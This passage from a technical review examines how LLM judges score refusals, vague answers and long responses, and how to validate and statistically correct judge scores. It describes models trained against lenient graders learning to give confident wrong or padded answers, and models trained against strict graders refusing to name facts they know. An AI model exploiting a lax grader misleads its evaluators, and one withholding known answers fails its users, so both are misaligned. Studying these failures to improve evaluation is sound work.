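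*The Illusion of Progress* gave its judge and annotators a separate "refuse" label but then counted every refusal as a hallucination. With five examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions and 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions. On both datasets, about 27% of the answers labelled as hallucinations were refusals, in which the model had not made up an answer. The SQuAD questions came without their passages, so "I don't know" was often the honest response.

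Counting refusals as incorrect lowers the score of a detector that correctly treats "I don't know" as harmless and raises the score of one that flags every refusal. It also makes ROUGE appear to agree with people on refusals, because ROUGE automatically marks "I don't know" as incorrect. The published agreement figures merge "refuse" with "incorrect", so they don't show how often the judge and the annotators identified the same refusals.

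Direct evidence on recognising abstentions comes mainly from the two small checks described earlier, which used 150 test responses for AbstentionBench and 100 maths examples from Li and colleagues. Correctness has been checked on far more answers, with nearly 25,000 labelled by Wang and colleagues alone.

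## Where rubric judges fail on refusals and long answers

A judge that matches human graders on nine answers in ten can still make most of its errors on refusals and long answers. Some come from the rubric, which a benchmark's makers can rewrite, and others from the language model that applies it.

### Vague answers under the LoCoMo prompt

Many LoCoMo scores depend on one judge prompt, which *ERSkill* (2026), a paper on memory retrieval, prints in full. The prompt instructs the judge to give a binary verdict, grade generously, and accept any response that "touches on the same topic" as the gold answer. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) uses the same wording.

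The clause is probably there to keep long replies from being marked wrong, since the same sentence says that a response may be much longer than the gold answer. But a response can share a topic with the gold answer without answering the question. If the user asks why Maya left her job and the gold answer is "She wanted to work outdoors", the reply "She had been thinking about her career" is on topic but evasive. "There is no record of why Maya left her job" is also on topic, but it is an over-abstention. A judge that followed the prompt literally would accept both. The prompt has a stricter rule only for questions about time, which requires the same date or period as the gold answer, and it has no rule for refusals.

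In *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), Penfield Labs tested this leniency directly by generating wrong but on-topic answers to all 1,540 questions and grading them with GPT-4o mini and the prompt from published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, so most of the wrong answers it accepted were ones that identified the topic but left out every detail.

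A judge that accepts vague answers favours evasive systems. Suppose three systems each answer 60% of questions correctly. On the rest, one gives vague answers, one gives specific wrong answers and one says "I don't know". If the judge accepts every correct answer, 63% of the vague ones, 11% of the specific wrong ones and none of the refusals, the vague system scores 85%, the one that gives specific wrong answers scores 64% and the one that says "I don't know" scores 60%.

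If two systems make equally vague errors, the judge narrows the gap between their scores but keeps their order. The ranking becomes unreliable when one system's errors are vaguer than the other's. Penfield Labs therefore goes too far in concluding that score differences smaller than the 63% acceptance rate can't be interpreted.

Penfield Labs released its scripts and a full list of the errors it found, but it doesn't say in the post whether it sells a memory system. If it sells one, it would benefit from discrediting a benchmark its rivals use, so independent checks are valuable.

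Penfield Labs found errors that affect scores in 99 of LoCoMo's gold answers, or 6.4%. *LazyMem* (2026), a paper on another memory system, supports this finding. Three experts checked 314 LoCoMo questions for that paper and found errors in the gold answers to 19, or 6.1%. *Mnemosyne* (2025) reports individual cases, including one where a man had shared his graphic design certificate but the gold answer is a guess that his degree is in political science or public administration. The paper's own system answered "Mechanical Engineering", which doesn't match the certificate either.

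Errors in the answer key can also penalise correct refusals. One gold answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation contains only "this beauty" and a photo captioned "a red sports car". The best reply would be that the user never named the car's model, but a judge following the key would mark that reply wrong.

The 62.81% figure has less independent support. The experts in *LazyMem* checked every judge label and found that, for the paper's own system on LoCoMo, the judge erred only by rejecting correct answers. *A-TMA* (2026) uses Llama 3.3 70B as a judge with three labels. A human annotator chose the same label as the judge for 72% of 50 LoCoMo outputs and 88% of 50 outputs from another benchmark. Merging "correct" with "partially correct" raised agreement over all 100 outputs to 93%. The remaining disagreements were mostly about partial credit, such as when an answer named the right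 person or thing but omitted a necessary qualifier.

These checks used answers from real systems, whereas Penfield Labs wrote answers to exploit the prompt. Its figure therefore measures how often the judge accepts one kind of wrong answer, not the share of LoCoMo points that systems received for wrong answers.

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) uses a stricter LoCoMo prompt that rejects answers too vague to be equivalent to the gold answer. The paper doesn't compare this prompt with the lenient one, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The stricter prompt is also flawed because it includes the gold answer and the response but not the question. If the gold answer is "Maya moved to Lisbon in March 2021" and the response is "Maya moved to Lisbon", the judge can't determine whether the user asked where or when she moved.

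An LLM judge can also distort scores by being too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, two researchers graded GPT-4o's answers and compared their labels with an LLM judge's. The judge wrongly failed 10.8% of the answers and wrongly passed 0.9%, which lowered GPT-4o's measured accuracy from 72.0% to 62.1%. The researchers accepted answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough, while the judge tended to reject them.

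### Refusals at the bottom of a scale

The judges in *Beyond Recall* compared predictions about how historical figures behaved with passages from those figures' autobiographies. The rubric gave refusals the lowest score on a five-point scale and wrong predictions about the right person the second lowest, so a judge that applied the rubric correctly would score a wrong guess higher than an honest refusal.

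The paper's audit examined 192 refusals, which a program had identified by phrases such as "I cannot confirm". Five judges scored each refusal, and the average was between 1.0 and 1.5 for 82.8% of them. Another 18 (9.4%) averaged at least 2.0, including six (3.1%) that averaged at least 3.0.

The paper calls these over-credit rates, but they measure departures from the rubric, not from human judgement, because no people labelled the responses. A score of 2 only rates a refusal as equal to a wrong prediction, so anyone who thinks an honest refusal is at least as good as a wrong guess would say the judges partly corrected a bad rubric. The 3.1% are harder to defend, since a score of 3 means the response addressed the right kind of behaviour but predicted the wrong outcome.

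The rates also depend on which model refuses. With a longer phrase list and a larger sample, 14.3% of refusals by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26.3% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored at least 2.0. Sonnet's refusals tended to describe how the person might have behaved and then disclaim the prediction, and the judges apparently gave credit for the description.

Longer responses also scored higher when the model had no information about the person, with a correlation of 0.60 between length and score. The correlation was close to zero when the model had facts. The paper attributes the first correlation to hedging, related facts and offers to clarify the question, all of which can look like effort. But that correlation covers every response the model gave without information, not just refusals. Under this rubric, a short refusal should score lower than a longer attempt at a prediction, so part of the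 correlation may be legitimate.

A further test casts doubt on whether reciting facts raises the score. Refusals by models with a memory system scored 0.21 to 0.23 points higher than refusals without any context, whether or not they quoted the retrieved text. The scores of refusals with and without quotes differed by only 0.03 points.

Truncation may be a simpler explanation. The printed judge prompt includes only the first 1,500 characters of each response, and responses with middling or high scores averaged about 2,800. If a model began with plausible background and disclaimed it near the end, the cutoff would have removed the disclaimer. The paper doesn't test this, but anyone reusing the setup can avoid the risk by passing the full response to the judge.

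The paper proposes scoring refusals separately and controlling for length, but it leaves both repairs for future work.

### Padding and long justifications

*Beyond Recall* also tested whether its judges penalise length. The researchers gave each judge the true passage as the response, then only its first sentence, then the whole passage followed by generic padding. A perfect judge would give the whole passage a 5 with or without the padding.

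| Judge | Whole passage | First sentence | Whole passage with padding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.00 | 3.80 | 5.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4o | 5.00 | 4.05 | 3.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 4.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.00 | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.15 | 2.85 | 1.20 |

Padding didn't affect the three Claude judges' scores, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the padded passage lower than its first sentence alone. The rubric had no rule for extra text, so each judge applied its own standard.

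This test's constructed examples can reveal a bias, but a judge that scores them harshly may not score ordinary answers harshly. On the study's real responses, the two Gemini judges gave scores about one point higher than the other five.

Long justifications can also help wrong answers pass. Ren and colleagues used fixed rules to rescore 12,234 responses from their memory benchmark, all to questions whose answers a program can check. On 5.4% of items, the LLM judge accepted an answer that the rules rejected, and on 1.0% it rejected an answer that the rules accepted. Three systems dropped out of the top ten under the rules, and all three had written long justifications that the judge credited. Ren and colleagues still conclude that the judge's leniency doesn't reorder the top of the leaderboard.

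On refusal questions, the judge over-credited 5.7% of 2,583 items and under-credited 1.4%. The rules marked only 26.2% of the responses wrong, so the judge accepted about 22% of those. Some of these may be correct refusals in wording that the rules didn't recognise, since fixed rules struggle with paraphrases just as phrase lists do.

Other evidence suggests that length has little effect on judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a verbosity bias below 0.011 for every judge it tested. Two of those judges, both in production use, had a position bias above 0.10, meaning that the order of the responses affected their choices far more than length did. But the judges were choosing between two responses under a single rubric, so the finding about length may not hold for a judge that grades one response at a time and has no shorter answer to compare it with.

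These results are compatible if the content of the extra words matters more than their number. Generic padding can make a complete answer look unfocused, and a justification can make a wrong answer look well reasoned. A length test should therefore include padded correct answers and wrong answers with persuasive explanations.

### Judging without a gold answer

Some evaluations have no gold answers, so the judge must rely on its own knowledge. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested this setting in three languages. They first measured each judge's knowledge of the task, then added a reference answer to the prompt and varied its position. As their title indicates, judges without a reference can be too lenient.

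In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), four open models of 9 to 13 billion parameters judged two slightly smaller models' answers to trivia questions. With the usual cut-off, a probability of 0.5 that the answer is correct, the judges accepted between 18% and 55% of the wrong answers.

Asking a judge to be more cautious barely helped. When Yue and Vance told one judge to accept only fully correct answers that it was certain about, its acceptance rate fell from 70% to 68% for one model's answers and from 80% to 76% for the other's. Raising the cut-off until the judges accepted only about 35% of all answers had a much larger effect. They then passed only 1% to 3% of the wrong answers but also rejected 43% to 59% of the right ones.

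Giving the judge a gold answer is a better fix. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on 500 pairs and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect answers. Guessing would score 0.5. The judge scored 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with background information and 0.919 with the gold answer. Part of the gain was easy to achieve because the correct answers in this test repeated the gold answer.

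A gold answer can be less helpful for long responses. In the same paper, a judge given reference summaries while checking 310 other summaries for errors flagged more correct sentences as wrong than it did without them. The increase was statistically significant under a strict way of scoring the judge (p = 0.047) but not under a generous one (p = 0.133), so it may be due to chance. The paper's plausible explanation is that a gold answer helps when only one answer is acceptable, but when many are, the judge may treat a harmless difference as an error.

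Judges don't always follow the gold answer they receive, either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced gold answers with different ones and found that judges often relied on their own knowledge instead. This would be useful when the answer key is wrong, as it is for about 6% of LoCoMo questions. But it is harmful for questions about a private conversation or a fictional story, where the judge's general knowledge may contradict the correct answer. The paper suggests training judges on such conflicts but doesn't test this.

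### Changes in wording and scale

The same judge applying the same criteria can give different labels when the instruction is worded differently. *JudgeSense* measured this for 25 judges on 880 items. One pair of prompts was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both with a yes-or-no answer. The study also repeated each prompt unchanged to subtract the disagreement that occurs without rewording.

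Rewording reduced agreement on all four of the benchmark's tasks. The largest loss, roughly three times the next largest, came when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Of the 16 judges with reliable results on every task, 14 lost the most agreement on coherence. It was still the least stable task when the five scores were merged into two labels afterwards, so the number of labels can't be the only cause. Rating coherence may be less clear-cut than checking a fact.

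The numbers on a scale also affect a judge's scores. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria the same but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then converted each reversed score s back to the normal scale as 6 − s. If a judge followed the descriptions, its converted scores would match its scores on the normal scale.

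Kim and colleagues tested whether seven judges gave the same scores on five benchmarks when the scoring scale was reversed. In 30 of the 35 judge-benchmark combinations, reversal reduced agreement by more than two percentage points beyond the judge's normal variation. When judging summaries, for example, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when they repeated the normal prompt, but only 80.8% of the time when they reversed the scale.

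Kim and colleagues address this by scoring each response with the scale in both directions and averaging the results. For example, a normal score of 4 and a reversed score of 1, which converts to 5, average to 4.5. They report that averaging makes the score depend less on the scale's direction without reducing agreement with people. It requires twice as many judge calls, and it wouldn't fix a rubric that puts refusals at the wrong point on the scale.

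For its factual task, *JudgeSense* excludes questions whose only defensible answer is a refusal, so it can't show whether small changes in wording affect how judges label "I don't know".

### Wrong answers counted as abstentions

A judge can also confuse a wrong answer with an abstention, even when it recognises that the response is not correct. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that common scores value abstentions differently. Accuracy treats an abstention like a wrong answer, the hallucination rate treats it like a correct one, and accuracy minus the hallucination rate puts it halfway between. Confusing a wrong answer with an abstention therefore leaves accuracy unchanged but alters the other two scores.

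Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstains on 15. If the judge mistakes five of the wrong answers for abstentions, perhaps because they begin with a disclaimer, the scores change as follows:

| Score | True value | With five errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate | 25% | 20% |
| Accuracy minus hallucination rate | 35 points | 40 points |
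| Coverage | 85% | 80% |
| Error rate per answer given | 29% | 25% |

The problem doesn't show up in accuracy, but it improves or shifts every score meant to measure caution. A validation study that only compares "correct" with "not correct" would also miss it.

Disagreement between judges about abstentions can reverse a comparison between models. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, rejudging the same answers to a 500-question benchmark changed only three labels, but switching judges reversed the ranking of two language models that answered from the same retrieved memories. One judge put the second model five questions behind the first, and another put it two ahead. The abstention questions accounted for the entire reversal. The five-question gap was within the margin of error, so neither judge's ranking deserves much weight.

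### Training on a judge's verdicts

Judge errors also affect training when developers use the verdicts as rewards. Yue and Vance trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". They gave 1 point for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for an abstention. They compared graders over 814 training runs.

The table shows results on new questions from PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works. The last column is from a separate test on the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. It gives the share of capitals that the model knew before training but refused to name afterwards. Each cell lists the figure for Qwen first, then the figure for Llama.

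| Grader | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Known capitals refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer key | 10%, 11% | 38%, 10% | 0%, 2% |
| Lenient judge, no gold answer | 31%, 18% | 7%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| Strict judge, no gold answer | 2%, 0% | 63%, 61% | 82%, 98% |
| Judge with the gold answer | 7%, 9% | 41%, 11% | 0%, 0% |

Both models almost stopped abstaining under the lenient judge, because it often gave wrong answers a full point while "I don't know" earned only half a point. Raising the credit for abstaining to 0.85 and slightly changing the training method only partly solved the problem. Qwen then abstained on 17% of questions, compared with 38% with the answer key, and gave twice as many wrong answers.

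The strict judge caused a different problem. Among its 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other such capitals it could name before training, none of which had appeared in the training questions. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for about 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had not removed the knowledge.

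To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient set of verdicts and changed only those on the 12 capitals. Llama refused 5% of questions about unseen capitals of former states when all 12 were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Its overall abstention rate was 8% in one case and 6% in the other, so the usual summary figures would not have revealed the refusals in this category. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges rejected the same answers.

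Models trained with a grader that rewarded long answers also wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

Going back to string matching can do just as much harm. On NQ-open, it marked 37% to 39% of correct answers wrong because their wording didn't match the answer key. Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions, and Qwen answered "I don't know" to every question in four of six runs.

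Yue and Vance tested a fix that needs no judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they used the shared answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". On average, training this way scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of training with the real answer key, and the resulting models refused only 9% and 11% of questions about capitals they knew. The method worked less well for Qwen on TriviaQA, where the model was often confidently wrong, so choosing the agreement cut-off still requires some labelled questions.

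Another option is to keep abstention out of training. Zhang and colleagues train a model only to answer correctly, then withhold answers to which a separate program assigns low confidence. When answering the same share of questions, this method had an error rate on average 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than those of three methods that train a model to abstain. The reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, so no grader has to decide how much credit "I don't know" should get.

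Both studies used small models and short factual questions. Yue and Vance did not test whether a judge's uncertainty spreads the same way when models write long answers.

### Repairs with evidence behind them

The best-supported fix for short factual questions is to give the judge a correct gold answer. This raised balanced accuracy in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, and it let Yue and Vance use the same judge model to train abstention without losing a whole category.

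Some faults are smaller in newer judge models, but a newer or larger judge is not necessarily more stable. In *Beyond Recall*, GPT-5.4 penalised padding much less than GPT-4o did. In the scale-reversal test on summaries, GPT-4o mini lost 25 points of agreement and GPT-5 mini lost 4. But GPT-5.4 lost more than 15 points of agreement when it used a ten-point scale, and the larger of two Qwen3.5 judges did worse than the smaller one on four of the five benchmarks.

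*EvalMem* (2026) reports the most encouraging result on ordinary memory answers. Its judge, GPT-5 mini, receives either a gold answer or the expected refusal, so it doesn't have to determine which questions are unanswerable. It agreed with human labels on 96.7% of a random sample (kappa 0.91). It disagreed on only four answers, which implies a sample of about 120. The disagreements involved long answers that combined the correct value with outdated details, replies to unanswerable questions that hedged before guessing, and dates in a different format.

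There is less evidence that rewriting rubrics helps. Owolabi added a clause on terse answers after seeing the judge mark them down, but these papers report no before-and-after comparison for the stricter LoCoMo prompt or the separate refusal score proposed in *Beyond Recall*. Grading Penfield Labs' vague answers again with only the "same topic" clause removed from the LoCoMo prompt would show how much of the 62.81% is due to that clause.

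## Choosing and checking a scorer

A scorer only has to be accurate on the answers it will grade. If every answer is a letter from A to D, exact match makes no mistakes that a judge could fix. Free wording, long answers and abstentions each make scoring harder, and each increases the number of human labels needed to check how far to trust the scores.

### Which scorer suits which answers

Exact match is adequate when the benchmark fixes the permitted answers. On Banking77, where the answers are category labels, it agreed with the judge. It can also handle abstentions if the model reliably uses a fixed form. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) train a small model to write "I don't know" in a marked box when a question has no answer, and they use a simple rule to check for the box.

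Overlap metrics are adequate for answerable questions when the gold answers and responses are both short spans in the same style. They also work as a quick regression check. If a developer changes only the retrieval code and keeps the same answering model and prompt, they can recompute token F1 after every change and read the responses when the score changes. Token F1 is unreliable for comparing systems that use different prompts, since changing the prompt alone moved it by 34 points on LoCoMo.

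A small trained matcher accepts paraphrases and costs less to run than a large judge. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang and colleagues use one, xVerify-3B, to check whether a refusal correctly explains what is missing. They first rewrite the user's question to ask why it is unanswerable, so the matcher compares two explanations of the same problem. They chose xVerify for training because its strictness makes it harder for the model to exploit, but switched to the stronger o4-mini for the final evaluation because its judgements were closer to people's.

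Their training reward, however, would make a poor benchmark score. On answerable questions, it deducts a point for "I don't know" but nothing for a wrong answer. Even with a perfect explanation, abstaining raises the expected score only if the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable.

Matchers also differ in their inputs. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefBERT, a model with only 150 million parameters that predicts how people would rate a long answer against a reference. Like the overlap metrics, PrefBERT doesn't take the question as an input.

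An LLM judge with a gold answer is the best default for scoring short facts that can be worded freely, especially when some responses are abstentions. Long explanations need a checklist, because a single gold answer can't cover every acceptable response. *Rubricon* (2026) tested four checklist judges on more than 3,400 expert-labelled pairs of a response and a criterion, and GPT-5 mini did best.

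A badly written checklist can make a judge reject correct answers. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had judges grade security reports that either were correct or contained a planted flaw. Judges using handwritten checklists passed about 96% of the correct reports. With checklists written by a language model, they passed about 4%, mostly because those checklists demanded content that the task didn't require. Changing the judge model made a difference of only a few points.

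Adding checks can also make a checklist too strict. If a response must pass ten checks, and each independently fails 5% of correct responses by mistake, only about 60% of correct responses (0.95¹⁰) pass. Allowing one failed check raises this to 91%, but it also lets through any flawed response that only one check catches.

### The best case for overlap metrics

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that BLEU can predict which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. They took about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, and had strong language models write reference answers to the same prompts. They then used BLEU to pick the answer closer to the references.

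| Method | Agreement with users' choices |
| --- | --- |
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

A reward model is a language model trained on human preferences to score answers. The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger one, which would make the gap even smaller.

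BLEU depends heavily on the quality of its references. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, agreement was above 72%, but with one from a very small Qwen model it was 60.9%, worse than always choosing the longer answer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's references, agreement was only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers. BLEU also did poorly on maths, where equivalent expressions can look different.

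BLEU even worked as a training reward. Training on it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, while training on the smaller reward model instead raised it to 45.9. But Li, Chang and colleagues got worse results with other similarity metrics. GPT-4 rated a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers 3.59 out of 5 before training, 3.37 after training on ROUGE-L, 3.49 after BERTScore and 3.98 after PrefBERT. Their references included Reddit answers, so weaker references may explain part of the difference from the BLEU results.

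None of this supports using BLEU to score abstentions. Chang and colleagues dropped ties, every prompt that any reference model refused, and every pair with an answer of fewer than ten words, which excludes a bare "I don't know". The remaining pairs mostly compare two attempted answers, and a user can prefer one even if both are wrong.

Strong references wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose the reference correctly reads "Your messages don't say when Maya moved to Lisbon". The invented answer "Maya moved to Lisbon in June 2019" gets a BLEU score of 0.31 because it shares four consecutive words with the reference, while "I don't know" gets 0 without smoothing.

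### Cost, speed and repeatability

BLEU takes almost no time to compute. Chang and colleagues timed a fast implementation at 0.0008 seconds per example and the smaller reward model at 0.039 seconds. Overlap metrics and fixed rules also give the same answer the same score every time.

Decision models are a newer option between small matchers and full LLM judges. They read a response and a set of criteria and return a probability for each permitted label, without writing text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three low-priced LLM judges on 5,003 judgements from seven benchmarks. The costs and times below are for all the judgements, and are calculated from the paper's published ratios where it gives no totals. The last two columns show agreement with human labels on the two sets with yes-or-no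 criteria.

| Judge | Cost | Time | Chemistry answers | Health conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | $0.06 | 29 seconds | 81.0% | 77.1% |
| Decider | $0.06 | about 2.5 minutes | 80.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.80 | 14 minutes | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.20 | 105 minutes | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20 | 16 minutes | 76.1% | 79.6% |

The decision models were about as accurate as the LLM judges at a small fraction of the price. Results were weaker on graded scales. On one set of chatbot replies, always predicting the same grade for each criterion matched 60.0% of the human labels, more than Jev or any of the three LLM judges did. A validation study should include a trivial baseline like this one. None of the benchmarks was designed to test abstention, so a decision model would need a separate check on refusals.

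The price range among ordinary LLM judges is just as wide. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that grading 1,000 health tasks costs $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, an open model. Opus used only 3.9 times as many tokens, so most of the difference comes from the price per token. Models trained with Gemma's grades scored on average within about one point of those trained with the best grader tested. But other LLMs assigned those scores, and a grader that is good enough for training may be too inaccurate for a published comparison, where its errors directly affect the result.

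Scorers also vary in repeatability. The Decider returned identical verdicts in two runs minutes apart. Over five runs, Jev changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of the chemistry judgements. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict in two runs on 71 of 82 items. In *Rubricon*, GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs.

A second judge is a weak substitute for human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer on 96.0% of the graded-scale errors that Jev made with the most confidence, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to an LLM judge saved money but, for the same reason, hardly improved accuracy.

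### Building the human-labelled sample

The sample should come from the systems under comparison, with their real prompts and answer lengths. It needs four kinds of response, each in a short and a long form:

| | Short | Long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | March 2021 | Maya moved to Lisbon in March 2021 after leaving her job |
| Wrong answer | June 2019 | Maya moved to Lisbon in June 2019 after leaving her job |
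| Justified abstention (no date in the messages) | I don't know | You mentioned Maya's flat in Lisbon, but I have no record of when she moved |
| Over-abstention (date in the messages) | I don't know | You mentioned Maya's flat in Lisbon, but I have no record of when she moved |

The last two rows contain the same words, so a labeller needs to know whether the question is answerable. Wrong answers should include both errors on answerable questions and made-up answers to unanswerable ones.

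A validation study can then follow these steps:

1. Have at least two people label each response without seeing the judge's verdict, and settle their disagreements. At TREC, people agreed with GPT-4o much more often when they saw its label first.
2. Continue until each of the eight groups has about 50 responses. If the judge gets 90% of a group right, the margin of error is then about eight percentage points.
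3. Use half of the sample to improve the rubric and keep the other half for the final test.
4. For each group, calculate the share of responses that the judge labels correctly. For correct answers this is the judge's sensitivity, and for wrong answers its specificity. For abstentions, count how many the judge labels as abstentions.
5. Add adversarial items: vague answers on the right topic, correct answers with padding, wordy refusals, and guesses with a disclaimer. Report them separately, because real systems may rarely produce them. The 62.81% acceptance rate for vague LoCoMo answers came from a test of this kind.
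6. Run the judge several times on the whole sample, including once with a reworded prompt, and count how many verdicts change.

Researchers should use their own labels, not the judge's, to fill the groups of correct and incorrect responses. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. If researchers label 100 responses that the judge accepted and 100 that it rejected, about 99 of the accepted responses and 33 of the rejected ones will be correct. The judge then appears to accept only 99 of 132 correct answers, a sensitivity of 0.75 instead of 0.95. Weighting the two samples by how often the judge accepts and rejects responses overall would correct the estimate.

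### Two rates instead of one accuracy figure

A scorer's overall accuracy depends on how many responses in the sample are flawed. One of the model-written checklists in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 89% if 90% of the reports in the sample were flawed, but 52% if half were. Researchers often build validation samples by planting errors, so they can easily end up with the higher figure. Asgari and colleagues therefore report the checklist's sensitivity (the share of correct responses passed) and specificity (the share of flawed responses caught).

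When flawed items are rare, a scorer can have high accuracy and still miss most of them. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used LLMs to look for flawed items in BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that test grammar. The LLMs agreed with the majority of human judges on 94% to 95% of the pairs but found only 9% to 20% of the flawed ones, while a single human judge found 47%.

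Both rates need rechecking after every change to the rubric. When Asgari and colleagues asked a language model to review and improve a handwritten checklist, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. The model also deleted an item from another checklist as too vague, although that item was the one that caught omissions nobody had anticipated.

### Correcting the headline number

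Once sensitivity and specificity are known, they can correct the judge's score. The judge accepts most of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 accepts 70% of a system's answers, the true rate is 0.60/0.85, or about 71%. The correction is small here because the judge's false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancel out.

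Suppose a lenient judge accepts 95% of correct answers but has a specificity of only 0.37, about what the vague LoCoMo answers imply, so it also accepts 63% of wrong answers. A system that is right half the time then scores 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.79, while a perfect system scores 0.95. The judge shrinks a real gap of 50 points to 16 and inflates weak systems' scores the most.

The corrected number also needs a confidence interval that covers both the test questions and the human labels. With n test questions, m₁ labelled correct answers and m₀ labelled wrong ones, the variance is approximately:

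[observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

With 1,000 test questions and 100 labels of each kind, the good judge's result is 0.71 ± 0.05 and the lenient judge's is 0.50 ± 0.18. If researchers ignored the lenient judge and had people grade 200 random answers, the margin would be ± 0.07. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85% to beat human grading with the same number of labels.

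Lee and colleagues give an unusually easy example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and accepts 30% of answers, so the corrected rate is 0 and the interval can't extend below it. If the same judge accepted 50% of answers, an interval that narrow would take almost 900 labels, according to the variance formula.

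The method also works with three labels. Researchers use human labels to estimate how often the judge mistakes each label for each of the others, then solve the resulting equations for the true counts. For example, the earlier judge reported 20 wrong answers and 20 abstentions because it mistook a fifth of the wrong answers for abstentions. The 20 reported wrong answers are therefore four fifths of the true number, so there were actually 25 wrong answers and 15 abstentions. Researchers should correct the counts for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, since the judge may make different errors on each.

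### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. As J approaches 0, small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the result.

The correction also fails when the judge's error rates differ between systems. The earlier vague and specific systems are both right 60% of the time, but the lenient LoCoMo judge would score them 85% and 64%, because its specificity is 0.37 for the vague system and 0.89 for the specific one. Correcting both scores with the average specificity, 0.63, gives 77% and 43%, which widens the false gap from 21 points to 33. Correcting each score with the judge's specificity for that system gives 60% for both.

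*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction increased that deficit to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Separate corrections removed this false confidence, but their interval, −64 to +53 points, was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

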